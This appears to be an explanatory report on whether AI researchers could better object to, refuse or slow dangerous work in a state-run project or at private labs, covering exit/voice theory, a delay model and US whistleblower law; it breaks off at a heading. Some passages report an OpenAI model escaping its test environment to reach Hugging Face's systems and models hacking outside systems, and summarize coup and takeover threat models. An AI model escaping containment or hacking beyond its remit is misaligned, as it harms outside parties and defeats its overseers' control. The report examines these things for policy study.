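# Researchers' power to object or refuse in state-run and private AI development

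## The question, the institutions and the ways to object

Scientists in state weapons programs and researchers at private AI companies have tried to stop, slow or redirect work they thought was dangerous. Some wrote memos or petitions, some resigned, and some went to a newspaper or a legislature. Their success depended partly on who employed them, which laws bound them, and whether others could continue the work without them. If AI development moved from companies to the state, would researchers gain or lose the power to slow or redirect it?

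A *state program* is AI development that a government either owns or directs and pays for, whether the staff are civil servants or contractor employees. A *private lab* is a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) with its own capital and decides what to build and sell. *Nationalization* means a government taking ownership or full direction of AI development. *Soft nationalization* means a government increasing its control over private labs through contracts, orders and rules, without owning them.

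### How the question became practical

In 2024 this was mostly a debate among forecasters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would gather frontier AI research into a new Manhattan Project. That December, Forethought published the research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches people across most mental work. Forethought considered it very unclear whether one centralized project would be better than several, but tentatively guessed that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

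By mid-2026 officials were making decisions that bore directly on the question. Early in the year the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its limits on military use. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to submit new models to the government for classified testing before release. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). In July, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) described early talks over a stake worth about $42.6 billion. A deal of that size would probably have needed an act of Congress.

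Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more than 5 percent. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public should share both the wealth and the decisions because AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. He proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The shares would go into a public fund that pays Americans. They would also carry as many votes and board seats as the company's own, which the government could use "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which calls for taking the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry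 for national defense.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of this. Thierer argues first that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who own part of an industry end up picking winners, so firms put their effort into pleasing politicians. The second argument is about speech. Because AI models shape what people read and learn, a government with a stake in the companies gains a way to influence information. Thierer would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

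The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer cites this as a warning about political meddling, but it is also evidence that a public stake can block a corporate decision, which is the power Sanders wants. Neither Sanders nor Thierer discusses whether officials would use that power because a researcher had raised an alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to addressing this. Its proposals for a government-led project include formal dissent mechanisms and stronger whistleblower protections, on the view that a centralized project needs protected ways for staff to report bad news to their superiors.

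Outright takeover is the less likely path. The Cairo Review expects a staged escalation in the United States, in which the government first learns what labs are doing through reporting and testing, then gains a say over certain training runs and releases, and then draws the labs into classified work and military supply. Hard nationalization would follow only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. The article also argues that if employees revolt against defense work, policymakers may not wait for the market to resolve the problem, and may use procurement pressure, security classification or the Defense Production Act. If so, a successful protest inside a private lab could itself lead the state to intervene.

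### Four kinds of institution

"State" and "private" are the ends of a range, and most of the interesting cases lie between them. Four forms cover the ground.

| Form | Who owns the work | Who employs the researcher | Who can order a halt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State lab | The government | The government | Officials | Arzamas-16, the Soviet bomb-design center |
| Contractor-run state lab | The government | A company or university | Officials; the contractor only within its contract | Los Alamos under the University of California |
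| Private lab under government pressure | The company | The company | Executives, though officials can delay or narrow a release | Anthropic in 2026 |
| Private lab selling to the public | The company | The company | Executives | OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 |

Most US nuclear weapons scientists have worked for contractors rather than directly for the government. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943, and contractors have also run the other two weapons-design laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Poneman writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the federal government lacked the technical and managerial capacity for the bomb program, so President Roosevelt enlisted industrial firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to work under federal supervision.

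The Energy Department's laboratories still rely on contractors. Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, counts over 95,000 of them under some 14,000 federal officials, who supervise them "at least theoretically!" Those figures cover civilian science as well as weapons, so they show the general pattern but not the number of bomb designers. The contractor controls the job and the government controls access to secrets, so a researcher who objects can lose the work by falling out with either one.

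The boundary between the two private forms has moved quickly. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that early in 2026 a member of the public asked OpenAI's head of national security partnerships whether the company's contracts would oblige it to hand an AGI to the Defense Department, and was told no: "We control which models we deploy". By July, NBC Palm Springs reported, the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT 5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Federal export controls had also delayed Anthropic's newest Claude models. It is hard to find a leading American lab that still fits the fourth form cleanly.

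On 29 September, however, six companies signed a one-page White House accord whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The contractor-run national laboratories and the AI companies are also working more closely, because federal policy now pushes the laboratories to collaborate with frontier labs, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes. The most likely future under soft nationalization is therefore a mixture, in which a researcher has a company salary, stock and contract but also needs the government's permission to see part of the work.

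### Ways to object, and what stands in the way

*Voice* means objecting from inside the organization, by memo, petition, vote or formal complaint. Google staff used it against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for military AI. *Refusal* means staying employed but declining a particular task. For example, an engineer might keep working on a model but refuse to adapt it for choosing targets. *Exit* means leaving or threatening to leave. Laura Nolan resigned from Google over Maven, according to Fortune (2026), and in 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Disclosure* means telling a regulator, a legislature or the public what insiders know.

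People combine these ways of objecting. Coxon's exit was also a public warning, which gave it much of its force. It drew a reply from Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who has stayed although he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman treats staying despite such a belief as nihilism. That judgment seems hasty, because only people who still work at a lab can use voice or refusal there. Whether those who stay do so needs to be checked case by case.

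*Retaliation* is punishment for objecting, from lost assignments or pay to dismissal or prosecution. Whistleblower protections are the part of employment law meant to prevent it. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that they protect workers who make reasonable disclosures about an employer. These laws suit AI poorly because a researcher may see a serious danger where the company has broken no rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover that case. LawAI, which studies law and AI, considers this the bill's most important feature.

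Four other arrangements limit what an objector can know or say:

- *Classification* is a legal ban on sharing specified government information with people who lack permission to see it. A lab employee who learned of an alarming result from the government's classified model tests could not lawfully publish it.
- *Compartmentalization* limits each worker to the information that their own task needs. Poneman describes how Idaho National Laboratory can help rival reactor companies by keeping its teams of scientists separate, so that no team sees another company's design.
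- A *security clearance* is government permission to see classified information, and nobody can do classified work without one. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away J. Robert Oppenheimer's, which ended the physicist's career as a government adviser.
- A *non-disparagement agreement* is a contract in which a worker promises not to criticize the employer. Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign one or risk losing equity they had already earned.

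The first three belong mainly to states and the last to companies, though companies also keep trade secrets and divide up access to them. Breaking a contract can cost a great deal of money, while disclosing classified information can lead to prison. A private lab that takes on classified work may subject the same employee to both sets of limits.

Two more terms come up in the disputes of 2026. *"Any lawful use" terms* are contract terms that let a government use an AI model for anything the law does not forbid. They remove the company's own list of forbidden uses, which internal objectors often appeal to. *Replaceability* is how easily an employer or a rival can do the work that an objector withholds. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* recounts how Palantir, a defense software company, took over the Maven contract after Google did not renew it in 2019.

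### Four tests for each case

Stories about brave dissenters are easy to tell and hard to compare. Four questions make the comparison more even.

1. Did someone who could act hear the objection?
2. What did it cost the objector?
3. Could outsiders learn of it?
4. Did the work slow or change?

Researchers can raise objections and still have no effect on what happens. Basu relays a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings had reached people with the power to act, which many objectors don't manage.

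The personal risk of objecting is hard to measure, because the record includes only the people who spoke. An institution may have no known retaliation because everyone there is too afraid of the penalty to object. A low count of punished dissenters is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how many people had doubts.

The third question matters because outsiders can apply pressure that insiders cannot. Ackerman complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs", and government involvement has not obviously helped. The leading companies agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials kept its terms from the public. A month later, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, urged the president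 to release the framework. An employee who thinks that a lab has broken its terms cannot easily make that case to people who have never seen them. Private ownership does give the public one source of information that a state program lacks, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

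The Maven contract shows why the question of whether the work changed needs two answers, one for the company and one for the project. Google's part in the work ended, but Palantir continued it. That outcome met the aim of objectors who wanted not to contribute to the work themselves, but not of those who wanted the military to go without the technology.

### Why the comparison is difficult

Most of the state cases are old and concern bombs, while most of the private cases are recent and concern software. Anyone who simply compares the two groups could easily mistake the effects of period, technology and political regime for effects of ownership.

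An atomic bomb needs rare material and enormous plants, so a government could control nearly every site where the work was possible. AI development began mostly outside government control. Poneman notes that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector, and concludes that the Manhattan Project analogy breaks down rather quickly. A physicist who left the bomb program in 1944 had almost no rival employer to go to, while an AI researcher who leaves today has several. This makes leaving easier, but it also means that a competitor may finish the work.

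The type of regime matters as much. Soviet weapons scientists worked under a government that imprisoned critics of all kinds, so their silence is little evidence of how state ownership affects dissent in a democracy. War matters too, since the early American cases took place while the country was fighting a major war. These factors mostly make state programs look worse for dissenters than state ownership alone would. The length of the record also distorts the comparison. Historians have had decades, and opened archives, to find out whether an objection in the 1940s changed anything, while some of the AI disputes are only months old.

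The result can change over time even when ownership stays the same. Google was a private company both when its staff campaigned against Maven and in 2024, when, Obsolete reports, it fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. Laura Nolan told Fortune that tech workers have less influence than they once did because of layoffs and cost-cutting. If she is right, some of the apparent freedom of private employment comes from the job market and can shrink without a government takeover.

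Some comparisons separate these influences better than others. The American and Soviet bomb programs shared a technology and, roughly, a period, so differences between them suggest the influence of the regime. The contractor-run laboratories had a private employer and a state owner, which helps show which of the two an objector had to fear. The most useful comparison would follow a single AI lab before and after the government increased its control, with the technology and most of the staff unchanged, but the record for that comparison begins only in 2026.

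## What theory predicts about one state project and several firms

Most theory on this question starts from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. He was mainly interested in how exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) affect each other.

Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers once they could switch to trucks, and it did not improve, partly because public money covered its losses. But the possibility of exit also gives voice much of its force, since managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when people can leave but hesitate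 to out of attachment, which he called loyalty.

The book treated exit as taking almost nothing and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that the effort of speaking up can become a benefit. That is plausible for researchers who like taking a stand alongside their colleagues. But the more people enjoy signing a letter, the less managers can learn from their signatures about who would resign.

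Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats the relationship between an organization's leaders and its members as a game. Members who dislike a policy can leave, and leaders who foresee this may change the policy to keep them. Members can also have voice, which here means the capacity to take part in setting policy. Leaving and voice both require some sacrifice from members, but voice gives them a share of what the organization gains when nobody leaves. This suggests that a researcher's threat to quit will slow a project only if the researcher would lose little enough by quitting for the threat to be believable, and if the departure would hurt the employer more than slowing down would.

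Even when an employer believes researchers' threat to leave, it may offer them something other than what they want. In 2017 DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away from the company. Obsolete recounts that Google raised pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Google evidently believed the threat, but it did not give them independence.

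### One employer or several

Competition between private labs makes a researcher's threat to leave more believable, because other labs are hiring, and riskier to ignore, because the departure may strengthen a rival. A researcher who leaves the country's only frontier project has to give up frontier work or go abroad. The project loses the researcher's labor, but no domestic competitor gains it. The project also has no customers to lose and, like the Nigerian railway, can draw on public money even as its critics leave.

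Private researchers can also leave to found their own companies. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites the people who quit OpenAI to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Some of these founders said they left to build AI with different values about safety. The essay argues that such startups show other approaches are viable and put pressure on the companies their founders left. Hirschman's worry also applies here, because OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object from inside. The field also gained another frontier developer, which would work against anyone who left hoping to slow AI development.

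Some people who can't leave an organization will still speak up, because they have more reason to fight for changes where they are. Hirschman also considered organizations that produce a public danger. Someone who quits still has to live with the danger, so quitting brings little relief. Such people may stay because they believe they are preventing something worse, and leaving gets harder as the situation deteriorates. Hirschman had in mind American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. A scientist in a single national AI project would be tempted to stay for the same reason, and so would a safety researcher at a private lab.

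The case for a single project is that if staff persuade it to stop, no domestic rival carries on with the work. Its leaders also have no domestic competitor's product launch to worry about, so they are freer to listen. In a Forethought research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that one project would probably mean less racing among Western developers, but give reasons to think the gain would be modest. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between several firms. Competition can also improve safety, because firms have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety work that makes them look responsible.

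That scrutiny matters especially to dissenters, because a warning about a model is often technical and the people best able to judge it work at other labs. The note argues that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. An engineer in such a project might persuade a legislator to listen and then find nobody independent who could judge whether the warning was right.

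Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that careful design would prevent the concentration of power they fear. A government could write checks and balances into the project, but its leaders could abandon these policies more easily than competing firms could ignore each other and survive. An internal dissent channel has the same weakness, since the leaders who open it can close it and their staff have nowhere comparable to go. Centralizing AI would reduce commercial pressure, but Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that did so to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

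Some readers of the note thought it understated the case for a single project. One argued that each attempt to build AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters, so more projects mean more draws. Another expected centralization to slow technical progress a great deal, and considered this the most important point. Both arguments could be right even if researchers had no influence, so they are more about safety than staff power. The urn argument does bear indirectly on objectors, who would have to prevent five draws instead of one if there were five projects.

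The paper lists ways its argument could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain a race between firms, and China might lack the computing power to speed up in response to American centralization. The paper also says that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems correct for researchers, because a single project with an independent inspector and secure jobs could easily treat dissenters better than a group of firms that routinely fire them.

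### How much delay an objection buys

A simple calculation can compare the two sides of this argument on one scale. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose objectors have a probability *p* of permanently stopping the leading project, and the next developer is *L* months behind and keeps going. If the objectors succeed, the technology arrives *L* months later, so the expected delay is *p* × *L*.

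If objectors at one of several competing firms have a 30 percent chance of success and the firm leads its nearest rival by two months, the expected delay is 0.6 months (0.3 × 2). Staff in a single national project have less leverage, so their chance might be 5 percent. If the nearest rival is now foreign and 12 months behind, the expected delay is also 0.6 months (0.05 × 12), because objectors succeed one-sixth as often but each success causes a delay six times as long.

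Let *q* be the chance of success in the single project and *M* its lead. The two arrangements produce the same delay when *q* × *M* = *p* × *L*, so the single project produces more when *q* is above *p* × *L* / *M*. With the numbers above, this happens if its staff's chance of success is more than a sixth of what it would have been at the leading firm.

The answer depends on how far behind the foreign rival is. If the rival is three months behind instead of 12, the break-even chance rises from 5 to 20 percent, and a 5 percent chance yields only 0.15 months.

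| Situation | Chance of a halt | Months to the next active developer | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm among several | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Single project, distant foreign rival | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Single project, close foreign rival | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| Six firms two months apart, staff at each act separately | 30% at each | 2 for each further halt | About 0.86 |
| The same six firms, staff act together | 10% for all six | 12 | 1.2 |

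The last two rows cover halts at more than one firm. When staff at each firm act separately, a halt at the second firm adds delay only if the first has already halted, so the expected delay is 2 × (0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ and so on), or about 0.86 months. If staff at all six firms can act together, even a 10 percent chance of success gives a longer expected delay, 1.2 months, because the next developer is then the foreign one, 12 months behind. Private researchers who coordinated across firms would gain much of the advantage that a single project gives its staff, and would keep their ability to leave.

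The model treats a halt as permanent, but real halts may be short. A halt delays development by no more than its own length or the firm's lead, whichever is shorter. If the leading firm stops for six months while a competitor is two months behind, development is delayed by two months and the firm loses first place. Its executives will know this when they hear the objection, so a short lead probably makes a halt less likely as well as less valuable.

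The calculation leaves out several other things. Foreign rivals may speed up in response to centralization, as Forethought expects China would, and the 12-month lead would then shrink. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea of an international project, which might remove the rival altogether. But a researcher who fell out with such a project would have almost nowhere to go. The calculation also omits partial changes, such as an extra month of testing or a ban on one use of a model, although these may be most of what objectors can win. And it assumes that objectors who leave do nothing for the next developer. If they join it and speed it up by a month, the 0.6 months among firms falls to 0.3.

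### Who can be replaced, and by whom

People often excuse dangerous work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, an excuse that laboratory experiments have also tested. It conflates two questions: whether the employer can replace the researcher, and whether a rival can replace the employer.

A top researcher at a private lab may be very hard to replace, but the lab has several competitors ready to take over its customers. The researcher therefore has power over the lab but much less over the technology. In a single state project, the government may have more control over each member of staff, but the staff together have more power over the technology, because no other domestic team can do the work if enough of them refuse.

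The Brookings essay gives the most direct account of how scarce AI researchers are. An AI technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay says that number has grown, but that very few people can extend what the best models do, and that standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more. It calls AI staff possibly "the most powerful workforce in modern history" and reports that lab executives agree in private. Readers can't check those conversations, but the pay suggests that employers believe something similar.

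Even on this friendly account, perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a risky model, because executives control training budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When people resign over a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas. In Gehlbach's terms, scarcity makes losing someone more damaging, but the employer still weighs that damage against what it would lose by giving in.

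Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to stop their employers from building AI that replaces human labor. Lovely doesn't use a model, but this comparison helps explain the distinction. For a company the size of Google, dropping one military contract is a fairly small concession, whereas giving up frontier AI would mean giving up its main goal. In a state project, military use might be the purpose, so objectors would find that concession hard to win too. On this reasoning, a 30 percent chance of a complete halt is a high estimate even for a private lab.

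Petitions give researchers a different kind of power. A thousand signatures can embarrass a company and show colleagues that they are not alone, but most signers are easier to replace than the leading researchers, and signing commits nobody to leaving. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter in 2026 against military uses of their models, and that over 600 at Google signed a later one, but the contracts went ahead. Petitions carry more weight when signers make a believable threat to leave en masse. Brookings recalls that OpenAI's staff got their fired chief executive back by threatening to leave together. That precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because reinstating a chief executive is a much smaller concession for a company than halting its main work.

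A petition is stronger if people the company cannot easily lose sign it. Alex Turner's attempt to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, fits this logic. Staff can also add pressure by withholding work selectively. Members of the new union at Google DeepMind in Britain told The Guardian that they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but continue with smaller updates so that managers would not notice. A hidden strike protects the strikers from retaliation, but managers have no reason to negotiate over a strike they don't notice, so strikers who want a policy changed would eventually have to reveal it.

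Lovely also addresses the objection that OpenAI or SpaceX would take any contract that Google's staff blocked. Lovely replies that workers at those companies have leverage too, and that one success sets an example for the others. In the delay model, this amounts to hoping that separate protests become a joint one. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on staff at the second firm objecting before their employer signs.

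### When AI does the research

This leverage depends on employers needing people. Lovely argues that researchers' power is near its peak because they are building the systems that could do their jobs. Once AI can fully automate AI research, a company can spend on chips instead of on its most expensive and least replaceable workers. Lovely therefore urges researchers to use their leverage while they have it. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about safety staff, whose implicit threat is always that they could leave. If AI can already do a large and growing share of a junior safety researcher's work, that threat is weaker.

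*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument to governments. Even dictators have so far relied on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace all of them. A strike would then achieve little, and a project could develop new weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. Davidson and his colleagues think the danger exists with several companies but is significantly higher with one project, and they advise governments to avoid centralization unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Their argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, so its relevance to staff today depends on how soon such AI arrives.

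The best evidence on how far an AI company still depends on its staff comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have only a partial view of how much the company still relies on its staff.

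In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) took the findings as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had thought. He was less sure what would happen next, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Lermen (2026) cites two company leaders who also expect automation soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research will involve no humans by the end of that year. Both companies profit from such expectations, so METR's measurements deserve more weight.

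Some research work is easier to automate than the rest. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it, and in its original data the length of task that AI could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays, but the models were weaker on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Engineers whose work a computer can check will therefore probably lose leverage first, while the people who choose research directions keep it longer. Those still able to object with any leverage would be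 a smaller and more senior group, many of them managers or close to management.

That unevenness makes it harder to act together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a movement against automation across the whole economy. When its opponent is strong enough, the movement has the best chance of winning if it is fully united. But each member must give something up at the start to unite, and gains only if that sacrifice is smaller than the rise in the chance of winning multiplied by the discounted value of winning. People who believe their own jobs are safe for years, or that the fight is hopeless, will stay out. Senior researchers might stay out while only junior engineers' jobs are at risk, then find few allies left when their own jobs are threatened.

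Individuals can also withhold what they know. Harvard D3 describes an experiment in which 41 percent of workers who had learned that their data could train AI refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. AI researchers could similarly withhold the practical knowledge that their replacements would need. This would be harder than withholding survey answers, however, because much of a researcher's knowledge is already in code and documents that the employer owns.

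Automation weakens staff in both state projects and private labs, and it may also reduce the difference between them. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals. In the delay model, staff are less likely to be able to force a halt as the lead grows. A private lab with a long lead and few people whose refusal matters would resemble a single state project, even if the government had never taken it over.

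Davidson and colleagues propose having AI systems supply part of the missing resistance. Developers would write rules requiring AI research systems to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert hidden loyalties into new models, and several independent groups would test whether the systems follow them. This would move the power to refuse from employees to whoever writes and checks the rules, so Davidson and colleagues want the models secured against senior executives as well as outsiders.

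## What the law lets researchers say, refuse and keep

Companies and government agencies face different legal limits on firing researchers who object. An American company can normally dismiss a researcher for any reason the law doesn't forbid, which is called at-will employment. A federal agency needs a work-related reason to dismiss a permanent civil servant, who can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A researcher who moved from a company into the civil service would therefore gain job security, but not necessarily more freedom to object.

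*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concluded that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, made the point in passing and noted that private companies build most of the models. The comparison holds up well for unclassified reports of lawbreaking but badly for classified work. For work that is lawful but dangerous, it depends on details that have not been tested much for either public or private employees.

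| Does US law protect this act? | Civil servant, unclassified work | Civil servant, classified work | Employee of a private lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking inside | Yes, about illegality, serious mismanagement or a specific danger | Yes, but only to cleared people, and the agency can withdraw the clearance | Mostly about illegality; California and New York go further |
| Telling a regulator or Congress | Yes, on the same subjects | Only through approved recipients | Depends on the subject and the state |
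| Telling the public | Yes, on the same subjects, unless a statute forbids it | No, and it can be a crime | Rarely |
| Refusing a task | If the order would break a law, rule or regulation | The same, with the same risk to the clearance | Usually only if the task is illegal; New York also covers dangerous activity |
| Striking | No, it is a crime | No, it is a crime | Yes over pay and conditions, much less over products |
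| Leaving for a rival | Yes | Yes, but secrecy duties continue for life | Yes in California; other states may enforce non-competes |

### Speaking inside

In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo arguing that a deputy sheriff had misrepresented facts to obtain a search warrant. Ceballos said his superiors responded by reassigning him and denying him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. This is a problem for government safety researchers whose official duties include writing risk assessments. The Constitution might give more protection to a letter a researcher writes to a newspaper as a citizen than to a memo to the boss.

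The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids federal agencies to punish employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Courts read the act narrowly and excluded many complaints that employees had made to their supervisors or in the course of their duties. Congress restored protection for those complaints in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012.

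Employees of private companies have no First Amendment claim against their employer. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 does protect employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. Protests about what the company makes get less protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labor dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, denied protection to two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. It reasoned that they had acted for the patients and not over their own working conditions.

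An open letter about a dangerous model looks a lot like that phone call. Researchers who write one can strengthen their legal position by tying the complaint to their own jobs, for example by protesting against the punishment of colleagues who raised concerns. But the act doesn't cover supervisors and managers, so it protects least the senior researchers whom a lab would find hardest to replace.

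### Telling a regulator or Congress

For a civil servant, the words "substantial and specific danger" matter most, because they cover dangers that involve no breach of the law. To decide whether a danger qualified, the appeals court that then heard nearly all such cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had told a newspaper that thin staffing endangered the public. She got her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal. The act doesn't protect mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision, so a researcher who thinks a decision is bad also has to show that it creates a danger.

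These rights also depend on how well they are enforced. Most federal whistleblowers must go through the Merit Systems Protection Board before they reach a court. Government Executive reported that former US pardon attorney Liz Oyer sued in September 2026 over her 2025 firing, calling the board "a dead end" after it had repeatedly failed to rule.

A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects contractor staff, who do most of the work at the weapons laboratories. A similar one protects employees of defense contractors. Both forbid retaliation for disclosures to Congress, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies), contract officials and certain managers, and both include the "substantial and specific danger" wording.

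That wording could matter to private AI labs, since several sell to the government. Bommasani and colleagues note that public-sector protections may sometimes cover private employees whose employer sells AI to the government. A Google or OpenAI researcher might therefore already have a federal right to warn Congress about a danger that breaks no law. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a court could require a connection between the danger and the federal contract. Some military AI deals, including OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award of 2025, have also used "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside ordinary procurement law.

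Intelligence staff have less legal protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and similar bodies. A 1998 law lets their employees take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general, but its definition of the term excludes differences of opinion on public policy. The 1998 law originally did not ban retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 added a ban, which the executive branch enforces without the ordinary route to a court. The contractor statute also has an exception for intelligence work. An earlier version of a contractor bill now in Congress would have extended its protections to the intelligence community, according to The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*.

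No general whistleblower law covers the private sector. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government, because most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. The paper names New York as the exception.

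A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. This helps researchers who think a lab has misled investors about its safety work, but not those who object to a grave risk that they think the lab has described honestly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections are strong, but they cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an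 engineer who trains the model may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

As Sayidali and colleagues point out, SB 53 also protects safety disclosures only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal test for civil servants has no such minimum.

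A few months before SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closed that one gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A breach of the framework can now be a violation of state law that an employee may report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general labor law.

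### The federal AI bill

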